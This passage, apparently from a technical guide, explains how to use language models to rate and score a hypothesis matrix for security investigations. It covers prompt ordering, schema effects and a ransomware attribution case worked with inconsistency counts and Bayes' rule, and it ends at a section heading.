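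Rating each cell in a separate call costs more, but the cost rises less than the number of calls. With separate calls, Rao and Callison-Burch made 4.9 times as many calls but paid only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost was for output, which the models had to write for every criterion either way, and some providers charged less when many prompts began with the same text. The cost ratio rose with the number of criteria, reaching about 2.5 for Gemini with ten, so it would probably be higher for a hundred cells. The illustrative prompt puts the instructions first, the observation next and the hypothesis last, so that the five calls for a row begin with as much identical text as possible.

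When a model scores several criteria in one call, their order also affects the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having six open-weight models score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, while rotating the order of the criteria. In 58 of 60 tests, one for each model and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position. The largest shift was 0.80 on a five-point scale, and the average shift for each model on each data set ranged from 0.21 to 0.53.

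The order of the answer options also affected the models' choices, and different models favored different positions. On the news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first of five options 28% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B chose the last 31% of the time. Without a preference for position, each figure would have been 20%. Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference. Averaging over different orders helped the more biased models, and random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. For the models that benefited, averaging over three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement from ten.

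### How far the grading results apply to a matrix

The halo result doesn't carry over directly from essays to hypotheses. An essay can be good on every criterion, so a favourable impression raises all its marks together. Hypotheses compete, so a favourable impression of one should raise the ratings in its own column and perhaps lower those in the others. The essay therefore corresponds to a column. Only the whole-matrix call produces all of a column's ratings together, so the result is a stronger argument against one large call than for a hundred small ones. Separate calls also can't remove a preference that is present in every call.

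Order effects apply most directly to rating a row, where the five hypotheses take the place of the criteria. The effects may be smaller in practice than Xu and colleagues found, because their prompt for several criteria told the models not to explain their scores, and the six models they tested were not the most capable available. Shuffling the hypotheses still takes so little effort that it is worth doing.

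The accuracy results apply least well to cell ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch could compare each judgement with a human label, but a cell rating concerns what the world would look like if a hypothesis were true, and analysts may reasonably disagree about that. A per-cell procedure could be more or less accurate on such questions than it was on essays and chat replies.

For most investigations, one row per call with the hypotheses in random order seems a reasonable default. Three shuffled runs of 20 rows take 60 calls. The code can keep the majority rating in each cell and send a person any cell where all three runs differ. It can then have the model re-rate the few rows that decide the ranking, one cell per call. Three such rows add 15 calls, for a total of 75, which is still fewer than rating every cell separately would take. If the row and single-cell ratings disagree on a decisive row,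 an analyst should read the evidence before anyone relies on that row.

### Reasoning before the rating

The prompt for one cell has the model write its explanation before the letter, so that the explanation can influence the rating. The size of this benefit is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that a demanding output format can interfere with the model's reasoning.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested four models on 100 competition-level maths problems. The models either reasoned in ordinary prose or filled in a long JSON schema with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% both ways. With the schema, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. On easy maths problems, format made no significant difference.

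The two drops had different causes. Haiku ran out of room in 49% of its JSON answers, which hit the limit of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). With four times the limit, it scored 84%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it hardly helped. Fan's explanation is that keeping track of the format competes with reasoning in a model already near the edge of its ability. In separate runs, letting the models reason freely and then convert the result to JSON recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

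The size of the schema made a large difference. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in another set of runs. Results are averaged over three runs, except for Sonnet with the full schema.

| Model | Prose | Answer field only | One reasoning field | Structured steps | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 92 | 96 | 94 | 93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 90 | 90 | 86 | 55 |
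| GPT-4o | 56 | 17 | 59 | 54 | 42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59 | 54 | 58 | 47 | 36 |

A single reasoning field barely reduced performance, but a schema with only an answer field sharply reduced GPT-4o's performance because it left the model no room to reason. Sonnet's last figure is less certain than it looks, since two later repeats gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes those results to a change in the provider's service because Sonnet's other results stayed stable. If that explanation is wrong, schemas harm stronger models more than the table suggests.

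Rating a cell is a shorter task than solving a competition problem, so the three text fields in the illustrative schema are unlikely to do much harm. Rating a whole matrix in one call is riskier, because a hundred cells at 80 tokens each need 8,000 tokens, about four times the limit that cut off Haiku's answers. The model may shorten its reasons in the later rows or stop before the end. Settings that force a model to answer only through a tool call are also risky. GPT-4o-mini solved only 10% of Fan's problems that way, because it wrote no reasoning before the call.

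The order of the fields had less effect in a task closer to an investigation. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested three models of about 8 billion parameters on 500 factual claims with the relevant evidence. Each model marked each claim as supported or refuted and justified its answer, giving either the verdict or the justification first. Putting the justification first raised accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% for LLaMA 3.1 and from 86.2% to 89.0% for LLaDA, but lowered it from 89.5% to 88.0% for Qwen3.

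These were single runs, and only the LLaMA comparison tests field order alone. Qwen3 had a separate thinking stage, so it could reason before writing either field. LLaDA generates the whole answer in parallel, and its verdict settled in the first few steps whichever order the prompt specified. That raises the wider question of whether a model's answer is fixed before its reasoning begins. Field order may not matter much for a simple choice when the evidence is supplied, but putting the reason first takes no extra effort, so it is still worth doing.

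An instruction elsewhere in the prompt can undo that order. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model was right in all 100 trials of a follow-up check that used a short prompt with four reasoning steps. When the same steps were placed inside a 60-line prompt for an interview-coaching product, it was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The long prompt also told the model to "Lead with specifics". In one reply, the model recommended walking and then correctly worked out that the car needed to be at the car wash.

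Jo tested only one question, and the two prompts differed in many other ways, so the instruction may not explain the whole drop. Security teams often want reports that open with the conclusion, but the instruction to do so should go in the later call that writes the report, not in the prompt that rates the cells.

### Why a valid schema doesn't make the ratings true

The following answer would pass a schema check:

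```
{ evidence_id: "E2",
  hypothesis_id: "H1",
  expected_if_true: "Activity on the employee's account.",
  comparison: "The login used the employee's account, as expected.",
  assumption_needed: "",
  can_judge: true,
  rating: "C" }
```

Each field has the right type, and the comparison is true but incomplete. It omits the foreign address and the badge, the two facts that make the item worth rating.

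*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measured the gap between valid and correct output on a task where code could check both. Four open models turned 300 restaurant requests into structured orders. With the provider's schema mode on, every order matched the schema, but the share that was also entirely correct was 81% for GPT-OSS 120B, 36% for Llama-3.1-8B, 31% for Qwen3-30B and 2% for Gemma-2-2B. In one request, the customer wanted no dairy but asked for cheese sauce on the fries. Qwen3 should have rejected it, but returned a valid order for fries with cheese sauce.

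Li's remedy is to check each order against the menu and the safety rules, and to refuse it if the check fails. An investigator has no such list of correct ratings, but a builder can keep a set of cells from closed cases whose ratings experienced analysts have agreed on, and have the model rate those cells again whenever the model or the prompt changes.

Sunkavalli's audit shows why such a set is useful. The 12 models agreed with human examiners about equally well on which essays were better, yet their average marks differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Moving to a newer model of the same family or provider shifted the marks in all five cases tested, by as much as 133 points. Marking the same 20 essays with the old and new models was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably. An update could also shift a model's threshold for calling an observation "surprising". If it did, ratings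 made before and after the update would not be comparable, even within one matrix. A letter rating carries less information than a mark out of 1,000, so the set would probably need more than 20 cells.

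## Scoring diagnosticity and ranking the hypotheses

Once every cell has a rating, arithmetic can rank the hypotheses. Heuer's rule counts the ratings against each hypothesis. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, also uses the ratings in favour. The two rules can put different hypotheses first, and neither can separate two hypotheses with identical columns.

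That last problem arises in the following illustrative ransomware case. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. As van der Horst, Kho and colleagues (2025), in *High Stakes, Low Certainty*, explain, victims who want to pay must first find out whom they would be paying, because a payment to a group under sanctions carries severe legal and financial risks. Suppose the investigator has four hypotheses:

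- H1: Group A, a gang that almost always steals data before encrypting it.
- H2: Group B, a gang under sanctions that steals data in about half its attacks.
- H3: An administrator whom the company dismissed the week before.
- H4: An unrelated criminal, not under sanctions, who uses group B's leaked software.

| Evidence | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The malware took its commands from a rented server abroad | C | C | N | C |
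| The ransom note has group B's usual wording | I | C | N | C |
| The intruder entered the network three weeks before encrypting the files | C | C | I | C |
| No data left the network | I | N | C | N |

### Counting the evidence against each hypothesis

The inconsistency score is the number of I ratings in a hypothesis's column:

score(H) = number of items rated I under H

The scores here are 2 for H1, 0 for H2, 1 for H3 and 0 for H4, so H2 and H4 share first place. C and N ratings have no effect on the score.

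A plain count treats every I alike. The weighted form allows for how badly an item fits and how far the investigator trusts it:

weighted score(H) = sum over all items of (weight of the item × severity of its rating under H)

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a common version that uses five ratings, from −2 for highly inconsistent to 2 for highly consistent. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings. In the formula above, severity is therefore 2 for highly inconsistent, 1 for inconsistent and 0 for everything else.

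The weights can come from the reliability field in the evidence ledger. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, gives each piece of evidence in an attribution default scores for reliability and credibility. It takes both from the Admiralty System, an intelligence grading scheme that judges the source separately from the information. These grades only rank sources and information from better to worse, so a builder who turns them into weights still has to decide how much less a poor source should count than a good one.

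That decision can change the ranking. Suppose the investigator gives the ransom note a weight of 0.5, because anyone can copy its wording, and the absence of stolen data a weight of 0.3, because the logs cover only part of the network. The date of entry keeps a weight of 1. H1 now scores 0.8 and H3, the dismissed administrator, scores 1, so H3 drops from third place to last. H2 and H4 still score 0, and no choice of weights can separate them.

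### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

Replacing each letter with a probability makes it possible to calculate how strongly each item favours one hypothesis over another. This is the likelihood ratio:

ratio(A, B) = P(item | A) / P(item | B)

P(item | A) means the probability of seeing the item if A is true. A ratio of 1 means that the item does nothing to separate the two hypotheses, and a ratio of 4 means that it multiplies the odds of A against B by four. Taking C as 0.8, N as 0.5 and I as 0.2, the four items give these ratios for H2 against each of its rivals:

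| Evidence | H2 against H1 | H2 against H3 | H2 against H4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented server | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Wording of the note | 4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Three weeks in the network | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| No data stolen | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| All four multiplied | 10 | 6.4 | 1 |

Bayes' rule combines all of this into a probability for each hypothesis. For each one, the code multiplies its prior probability, meaning its probability before any of this evidence, by the likelihood of every item. It then divides by the total of these products over all the hypotheses, so that the results add up to 100%:

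P(H | all items) = P(H) × P(item 1 | H) × … × P(item n | H) / total over all hypotheses

With equal priors, we can leave the prior out of all four products. H2's product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.256. H4 has the same product, H3's is 0.04 and H1's is 0.0256. The resulting probabilities are about 4% for H1, 44% for H2, 7% for H3 and 44% for H4.

The values for C, N and I are arbitrary, so it is worth checking how much depends on them.

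| Values for C, N and I | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 17% | 32% | 18% | 32% |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 4% | 44% | 7% | 44% |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1% | 48% | 3% | 48% |

The percentages change a great deal, but the order and the tie stay the same. Quoting "44%" in a report would imply far more precision than the letter ratings in the matrix can support. The matrix also gives no support for naming group B as the attacker, because every item fits the unrelated criminal equally well. An analyst who did so must have preferred H2 for some other reason, perhaps because group B is famous.

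Sometimes the investigator has a good reason to prefer one of them. If group B carries out three times as many attacks as the people using its leaked software, the odds are 3 to 1 before the investigator looks at any evidence and still 3 to 1 afterwards. Heuer's count leaves out prior probabilities, which is one of Mandel and colleagues' objections to it. When a verdict rests on a prior, the report should give the prior and its source so that readers don't mistake the verdict for a finding from the logs.

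### Diagnosticity depends on the pair

Analysts often label a whole row as high or low in diagnosticity. A British defence handbook that Mandel and colleagues quote recommends paying most attention to evidence that is highly consistent with some hypotheses and inconsistent with others. By that standard, three of the four rows in the ransomware matrix are highly diagnostic, since each contains at least one C and one I, but none of the three distinguishes between the two leading hypotheses.

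The label is partly right. The wording of the note is strong evidence against group A, and the date of entry is strong evidence against the administrator. But none of the four rows helps determine whether group B or a user of its software did it. An item therefore has a separate diagnosticity for each pair of hypotheses. With four hypotheses there are six pairs, and with seven there are 21.

An investigator usually needs only the ratio between the first- and second-ranked hypotheses in each row, which shows which rows the verdict depends on. If every ratio is close to 1, the investigator needs new evidence. In the ransomware case, that evidence might be that the note directs the victim to a negotiation website only group B controls. Rating it C under H2 and I under the other three hypotheses would raise H2 to 76% and lower H4 to 19%.

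A matrix that fails to separate the leading hypotheses can still help narrow the question. In their rare-earth example, Vink and colleagues read the matrix alongside its sources and found that the forecast depended on whether the United States and its allies could expand processing and magnet manufacturing quickly enough to rely less on China.

### Where the calculation assumes independence

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the items of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that if the investigator knew which hypothesis was true, learning one item would not change the probability of the others. Evidence from a single intrusion often fails this condition. For example, someone using group B's leaked software would probably get the ransom note and the server settings in the same package, so finding one makes the other much more likely.

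The full rule for two items has no such assumption:

P(item 1 and item 2 | H) = P(item 1 | H) × P(item 2 | H and item 1)

Suppose the second item is a security company's report that only quotes the ransom note. Once the investigator has the note, the report's content is certain under every hypothesis, so the second factor is 1 and the item adds nothing. If the code treats the two items as independent, it applies the factor of 4 twice and multiplies the odds of H2 against H1 by 16 instead of 4.

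Counting inconsistencies leads to the same mistake, though less visibly, because the quoted report would add a second I to group A's column. The dependence field in the ledger lets code merge such rows before scoring, whichever formula it uses. Items that are related but not copies of each other are harder to handle. The simplest remedy is to rate them together as one item, as the first invented case did with the foreign login and the office badge.

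Doubtful records need a different adjustment. Let *r* be the probability that a record is genuine, and *q* the probability of finding such a record if it isn't:

P(record | H) = *r* × P(event | H) + (1 − *r*) × *q*

If the ransom note has an even chance of being a plant and *q* is 0.5 under every hypothesis, its likelihoods become 0.65 for H2 and 0.35 for H1, and the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9. But *q* is the same under every hypothesis only when the error is accidental. Someone imitating group B is more likely than anyone else to plant group B's wording, so *q* should be higher under the imitation hypothesis. A single reliability weight can't represent this difference because it weakens the item equally under every hypothesis.

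Other evidence is genuine but hard to interpret. An investigator may not know whether group B would normally have stolen data from this kind of victim, which determines whether the N under H2 should be a C or an I. Code can run the calculation both ways. H2 leads H4 by 56% to 35% with a C, but trails by 24% to 60% with an I. Showing both results is more useful than averaging them because it reveals that the attribution depends on this one fact about group B.

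### The objection to ignoring support

Mandel and colleagues object that ACH throws away useful evidence. In their example, two hypotheses have these ratings for five items:

| Hypothesis | Ratings | Sum of the negative ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | −2 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1 |

ACH ranks B first, although four of the five items strongly fit A and almost nothing fits B. One suggestion is that ACH's rule of ranking hypotheses by the evidence against them may come from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan disproves "all swans are white", but an intelligence question is usually about a particular case, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single awkward fact rarely settles it.

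Whether A or B should rank first depends on how unlikely the item rated −2 is under A. Suppose the ratings from 2 to −2 stand for likelihoods of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A's product is then 0.066 and B's is 0.026, so A is about two and a half times as likely and the ACH ranking is wrong. But if the last item had only a 1% chance of occurring under A, B would be about four times as likely. The two hypotheses are equally likely when that chance is 4%. Heuer's rule is a fair approximation when an inconsistent rating means "nearly impossible", but not when it means "somewhat surprising".

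Bayes' rule also handles vague hypotheses better. They can rank first on a count of inconsistencies, whereas Bayes' rule gives more credit to hypotheses that gave the investigator reason to expect the evidence. If someone adds "an unknown actor" to the ransomware matrix with an N in every cell, it ties for the fewest inconsistencies, but the middle set of values puts it at 10%, and H2 and H4 at 40% each.

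Simply adding up positive and negative scores, as Roberts's tool does, is closer to Bayes' rule than it may look. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log odds after = log odds before + sum of the logs of the likelihood ratios

Support can therefore offset a contradiction, but only if the scores behave like logarithms of likelihoods. An item that is practically impossible under a hypothesis then needs a very large negative score. If the scale stops at −5, a few weakly supporting items can outweigh evidence that practically rules the hypothesis out, such as an alibi.

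Another of Mandel and colleagues' examples concerns the threshold for a severe rating. Three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against B. They differ only in how readily they use −2. All three give A a total of −5. The first analyst rates B −2 three times, for a total of −6, and ranks A first. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, which produces a tie. The third uses only −1, for a total of −3, and ranks B first. (The paper mistakenly reverses the first and third rankings.) A language model whose threshold shifts between calls or versions could produce all three rankings from the same evidence.

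### Trials with human analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested whether ACH makes analysts more accurate. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to two equal groups. One group had just completed ACH training and had to follow the eight steps. The other received the training only after the experiment and could use any approach.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 characteristics was in it. For example, the Acanda were 5% of the population, and 10% of them were under 40. They also knew that the man had answered truthfully about all 12. Each analyst estimated the probability of each tribe and rated how useful each characteristic was. The researchers took the correct probabilities from Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as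 independent: 8% for Acanda, 15% for Bango, 46% for Conda and 31% for Dengo.

| Measure | ACH group | Other group | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% | 100% |
| Average error in each probability, in percentage points | 26 | 21 | 0 |
| Correlation with the correct order of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Correlation of usefulness ratings with calculated usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

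The ACH group was much better at recognising which characteristics were useful, the only clear difference in the table. Its larger errors and less coherent probabilities could be due to chance. Mandel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ACH can impede analysis, a stronger claim than these results support. The experiment does show that analysts who had just learned ACH gained no measurable accuracy from it on this task.

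Analysts who used ACH also made little use of what they had recognised. In the group without ACH, analysts who judged the characteristics better also tended to give more accurate probabilities (a correlation of −0.42 with error). In the ACH group, this relationship was almost absent (−0.10). Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that ACH teaches analysts about the evidence by directing their attention along the rows, but then combines the evidence with a crude sum. They did not expect this finding and recommend repeating the test.

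They measured usefulness by probability gain, the amount by which knowing a fact raises the chance of naming the right tribe. Someone who knew only the tribes' sizes would guess Dengo and be right 45% of the time. Knowing whether the man is under 40 raises that to 58.5%, a gain of 13.5 points. Knowing whether he uses social media brings no gain, but learning that he does doubles the odds of Dengo against Conda, because 50% of the Dengo use it and only 25% of the Conda do. An overall usefulness score can therefore understate how well evidence separates one pair of hypotheses, just as a "highly diagnostic" label can exaggerate it.

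The scoring rule would not have helped much here, even if applied without error. If an analyst scores each of the man's characteristics −1 for a tribe when at most 25% of its members share it, and −2 when at most 10% do, all four tribes total −7, although their correct probabilities range from 8% to 46%. Removing the two characteristics that count against every tribe, as Heuer's fourth step suggests, puts Conda and Dengo joint first. Keeping the full matrix and marking everything below 50% as inconsistent instead puts Dengo last, although it is the second most likely.

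Simple corrections to the analysts' answers afterwards improved accuracy more. Dividing each analyst's four probabilities by their sum, so that they added up to 100%, cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 13. A more elaborate adjustment reduced it to 15, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought it down to 9. Averaging just three analysts' answers gave most of the benefit of averaging.

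These gains are less impressive than they look. Answering 25% for every tribe, without any analysis, would have given an error of 13.5 points, and averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But only averaging the analysts' answers improved the order of the tribes, so those answers contained some real information.

### What defenders reply

Mandel and colleagues also compared how well the two groups ranked the hypotheses. This comparison matters because defenders of ACH can argue that it is meant to rank hypotheses and should not be judged by exact probabilities. The ACH group's ranking was not measurably better, but both groups ranked the hypotheses so poorly that the experiment had little power to detect a difference.

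A second defence is that real cases are far messier, since analysts seldom know exact frequencies and nobody gives them a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues accept this, but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. One possible reason is that ACH might help analysts think of explanations they would have missed. The experiment could not measure this because it supplied all the hypotheses and evidence. It mainly tested the rating and scoring of the matrix.

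Artner and colleagues at RAND, the research institute behind the review of intelligence products, identified another gap: earlier experiments had tested individuals, whereas intelligence agencies work in groups. Participants in the trial by Mandel and colleagues also filled in their questionnaires alone. Heuer recommends a group for the first step, and the audit trail is useful mainly when a colleague examines it. A group might catch an odd rating or a missing hypothesis, but it might also agree too quickly. Only an experiment with groups could show which effect is larger.

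Artner and colleagues surveyed earlier experiments and found mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments at the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000. In a 2004 experiment at MITRE, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people without a professional intelligence background. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH part 1)*, an introduction for security practitioners, lists reduced confirmation bias as an advantage of ACH, but given the MITRE result, experienced analysts may not get that benefit.

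Mandel and colleagues consider most of this research weak, with small samples and missing or unsuitable control groups. In a 2014 experiment, the people without ACH were the most accurate. That result supports Mandel and colleagues' view, but they give it little weight because the report gave too little detail. They also reject a 2017 review by Coulthart that found the evidence for ACH highly credible.

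For someone building a workflow, these trials undermine the scoring rule more than the matrix. The ACH group learned something about the evidence by filling in the cells, but its conclusions didn't reflect what it had learned. Software can use the completed cells to draw the conclusion.

### Leaving the arithmetic to code

AI agents can fail at the same point, by not using evidence they have already seen. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) had agents choose experiments to diagnose organisms. In 91% of sessions, the agent saw evidence that distinguished the competing causes before giving its diagnosis, but only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct. In 97% of those sessions, the result of a single experiment was enough to tell causes apart. The agents had only a weak tendency to choose such experiments, but they usually came across the evidence anyway.

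Some ACH workflows leave this last step to the model. *Think-ACH*, another skill for a coding agent, builds a matrix, ranks hypotheses by the evidence against them, and adds a sensitivity analysis and a list of future findings that would refute the leading hypothesis. According to its description, it does analysis only, with no code. The main instruction file of *Structured Analysis Skill* gives the agent access to a command line, so the agent could run a scoring script, but the file contains no instruction to do so. With either skill, the model can write a total that doesn't match its column, or name a winner when there is a tie.

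The calculation needs only a few lines of Python:

```
likelihood = {"C": 0.8, "N": 0.5, "I": 0.2}

def score(column, prior):
    against = column.count("I")
    product = prior
    for rating in column:
        product *= likelihood[rating]
    return against, product

def rows_that_separate(matrix, first, second):
    return [row["id"] for row in matrix
            if row[first] != row[second]]
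```

The first function returns the inconsistency score and the product for Bayes' rule. The code then divides that product by the total over all hypotheses. The second function lists the rows on which two hypotheses have different ratings, and this list is empty for H2 and H4 in the ransomware case.

Both rankings are worth calculating because a disagreement between them is informative. If a hypothesis leads on Bayes' rule but has a more severe inconsistency than its rival, as in the example of A and B, the result depends on how damaging that one item is. A person should read the original record and decide whether the item is only surprising under the hypothesis or close to impossible. If a hypothesis leads on the count but not on Bayes' rule, it may be too vague for any evidence to contradict.

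The code can also restrict what the model writes next. When the rows that separate the two leading hypotheses favor neither one, the code should accept only a verdict that the evidence doesn't distinguish them, followed by a search for evidence that might. For the ransomware victim, that would mean finding out who controls the negotiation website before paying anyone.

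## Checking key assumptions

The arithmetic is only as reliable as the rows of the matrix. In the ransomware case, one of the two ratings against group A is based on the wording of the ransom note, and it counts only if nobody chose that wording to mislead the investigators. A key assumptions check makes such premises explicit. Software can then go further than a group at a whiteboard by recalculating the ranking without the evidence that depends on a doubtful premise.

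### The check as a workflow step

Heuer thought it a truism that analysts should question their assumptions. The difficulty is knowing which ones, and he counted it an advantage of ACH that the matrix shows which few rows drive the result. A workflow can start from those rows:

1. Code lists the rows that separate a leading hypothesis from any of its rivals. For each row, the model writes down what must be true for the ratings to be right, and adds any assumptions it recorded while rating the cells.
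2. The model marks each assumption as supported, conditional or unsupported. "Conditional" means that the assumption holds only in certain circumstances, which the model has to name.
3. The model lists the rows that depend on each assumption.
4. Code removes those rows and recalculates the ranking.
5. If the result changes enough to affect the verdict, the agent goes back to look for evidence about the assumption.

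Here are two illustrative records from the ransomware case, with the rows of its matrix numbered R1 to R4 from the top.

| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A1 | A2 |
| Assumption | The attacker did not choose the note's wording to mislead | The traffic logs would show any large theft of data |
| Stated in the draft report? | No | No |
| Status | Unsupported | Conditional |
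| Support or condition | None | True only of the part of the network that the logs cover |
| Dependent rows | R2 (wording of the note) | R4 (no data left the network) |
| What would overturn it | The note links to a website that another group runs | The internet provider's figures show a large upload |
| Group A's probability without those rows | 15%, up from 4% | 11%, up from 4% |
| Progress | Open | Open |

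Code fills in the recalculated probability and can check some of the other fields. It can reject a "supported" mark if the mark cites nothing in the evidence ledger or if its support derives from the row in question. For instance, a security company's report that only quotes the ransom note is not evidence that the note is genuine.

Some assumptions don't correspond to a whole row, so the code can't test them by removing one. One is that the list of hypotheses is complete. If that is in doubt, the workflow should return to generating hypotheses. Others concern a single cell, such as group B's neutral rating in R4, and there the code should keep the row and try other ratings, as before. The reference page *Key Assumptions Check* includes a useful question for such cases: could the assumption have been true in the past but be less so now?

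*Structured Analysis Skill* automates part of this loop. An unstated critical premise is one of the problems that trigger its automatic repair. It lists the remaining issues in a file, marking each as open, remediated, resolved or deferred, and a later run of the analysis starts from that file. This record matters because later work in an investigation builds on earlier conclusions. The Defense Intelligence Agency advises analysts to review their information periodically so that they don't start treating assumptions as facts. An agent that reads "group B's ransom note" in last week's findings has little reason to doubt the note's origin unless the findings label that attribution "unsupported".

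### Claims and unstated premises

The procedure depends on its first step, in which a model can easily list the wrong things. Roberts tried his assumptions tool on *Inside the Shadow Network*, a 2025 report by the intelligence company Strider Technologies about North Korean IT workers abroad. The tool gave GPT-4 no examples of what to look for, and produced 30 assumptions of what Roberts called "varying quality".

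His slides show six of them, each beginning "The document assumes". According to these six, the report assumes that the workers use false identities and front companies to get into Western businesses, that they take part in hacking and ransomware attacks, and that organisations in China ship equipment for them. These read like the report's findings. Its subtitle mentions the workers' "PRC Backers", so the Chinese involvement is something the report is meant to show. The other 24 items may be better, but these six would do little to help a reader test the report's reasoning.

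A claim is an assertion in a report that readers can ask the writer to support, while an unstated premise is something the argument needs but leaves out. Lumen Learning's *Evaluate Unstated or Suppressed Premises As Well As Stated Ones*, a course page on critical thinking, gives the example of a television poll that asked whether Senator Hillary Clinton was most out of touch with illegal immigration, border security or the American people. Every option assumes that she was out of touch with something, so anyone who picks an answer accepts that premise.

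If the claim about equipment rested on shipping records, the argument would need premises, for example that the company name in the records refers to one company rather than two with similar names, and that the laptops went to the North Korean workers rather than to another customer at the same address. A builder can tell the claim from its premises by supposing each one false. If the claim is false, the report is wrong about the equipment, whereas if a premise is false, the claim may still be true but the shipping records no longer support it.

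The same claim can be a conclusion in one part of a report and an assumption in another. A report might argue in one chapter that the workers use false identities, then rely on that claim in a later chapter to estimate how many there are. A prompt should therefore ask for the premises of one named conclusion at a time, instead of asking what a document assumes. It could also include two or three worked examples. The field that records whether the report states the assumption helps too, because many "yes" entries suggest that the model is summarising the report.

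Roberts's tool also had to process the report in pieces, because the whole was too long for GPT-4. A premise links evidence to a conclusion, and the two may be in different pieces. If a piece contains the conclusion but not the evidence, the model may label the conclusion an assumption. Roberts noticed this problem and wrote that the model often missed evidence in other parts of the report. The model can also miss a premise when a piece contains only the evidence, because there is no conclusion that would need one. Merging the lists afterwards removes duplicates but can't restore missing links between pieces.

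Current models can read a report of that length in one call, so it no longer needs to be split. Nobody has published a rerun of Roberts's test to show how much this improves the list. For a larger case file, the software can divide the material by conclusion instead of by page, and give the model each conclusion with all the evidence cited for it.

A comparison with human analysts suggests that more than one tool has this difficulty. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, John Borek and Seth Marcotte graded the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the scale that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, uses to rate analytic work. According to *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), an article from the University of New Hampshire, where Borek teaches, the models struggled wherever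 they had to break information down. They were weak at describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty, and distinguishing facts, assumptions and judgements. They rated highest for communication, a category that included clear argument and the analysis of alternatives.

The university's article gives no scores and no results for the human analysts, so the size of the gap is unclear. The pattern is still a problem for anyone who reviews a model's work by reading it, because models did well on the parts that make a report persuasive. Separate fields for the assumption, its support and its status require the model to break down the information, and they show a reviewer where it failed to do so.

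### Recalculating without the doubtful rows

The ransomware matrix compares group A (H1), group B (H2), the dismissed administrator (H3) and an unrelated criminal with group B's leaked software (H4). With the same illustrative likelihoods as before, removing rows gives these probabilities:

| Rows left out | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 44% | 7% | 44% |
| R2, wording of the note | 15% | 38% | 9% | 38% |
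| R3, three weeks in the network | 4% | 37% | 23% | 37% |
| R4, no data stolen | 11% | 43% | 4% | 43% |
| R2 and R4 | 32% | 32% | 5% | 32% |

Allowing for the possibility that the note was staged makes group A more than three times as likely, but still much less likely than the leading explanation. H2 and H4 stay tied, so the investigator still needs evidence that distinguishes between them.

In the last line, group A draws level with the leaders, which takes both doubts together. If the logs missed a theft, the ratings in R4 should be reversed, because data theft would be expected from group A, neutral for H2 and H4, and surprising for an administrator bent on revenge. With those ratings in R4 and the note left out, group A leads with 44%, against 27% each for H2 and H4.

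Removing one assumption at a time would have missed this result. Ten assumptions make only 45 pairs, and each recalculation takes a few multiplications, so the code can try every pair. When it removes an assumption, it should remove all the rows that depend on it together, because a single compromised machine may have produced several of them. Given this result, the agent should ask the internet provider for traffic figures, which would settle R4 either way, whereas studying the note's wording further would probably settle nothing.

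Leaving out the note's row also means assuming that the note is equally likely under every hypothesis. That assumption fails if an attacker wanted group B to take the blame. The matrix has no column for such an attacker, and recalculating it won't add one.

### When the attacker may have planted the evidence

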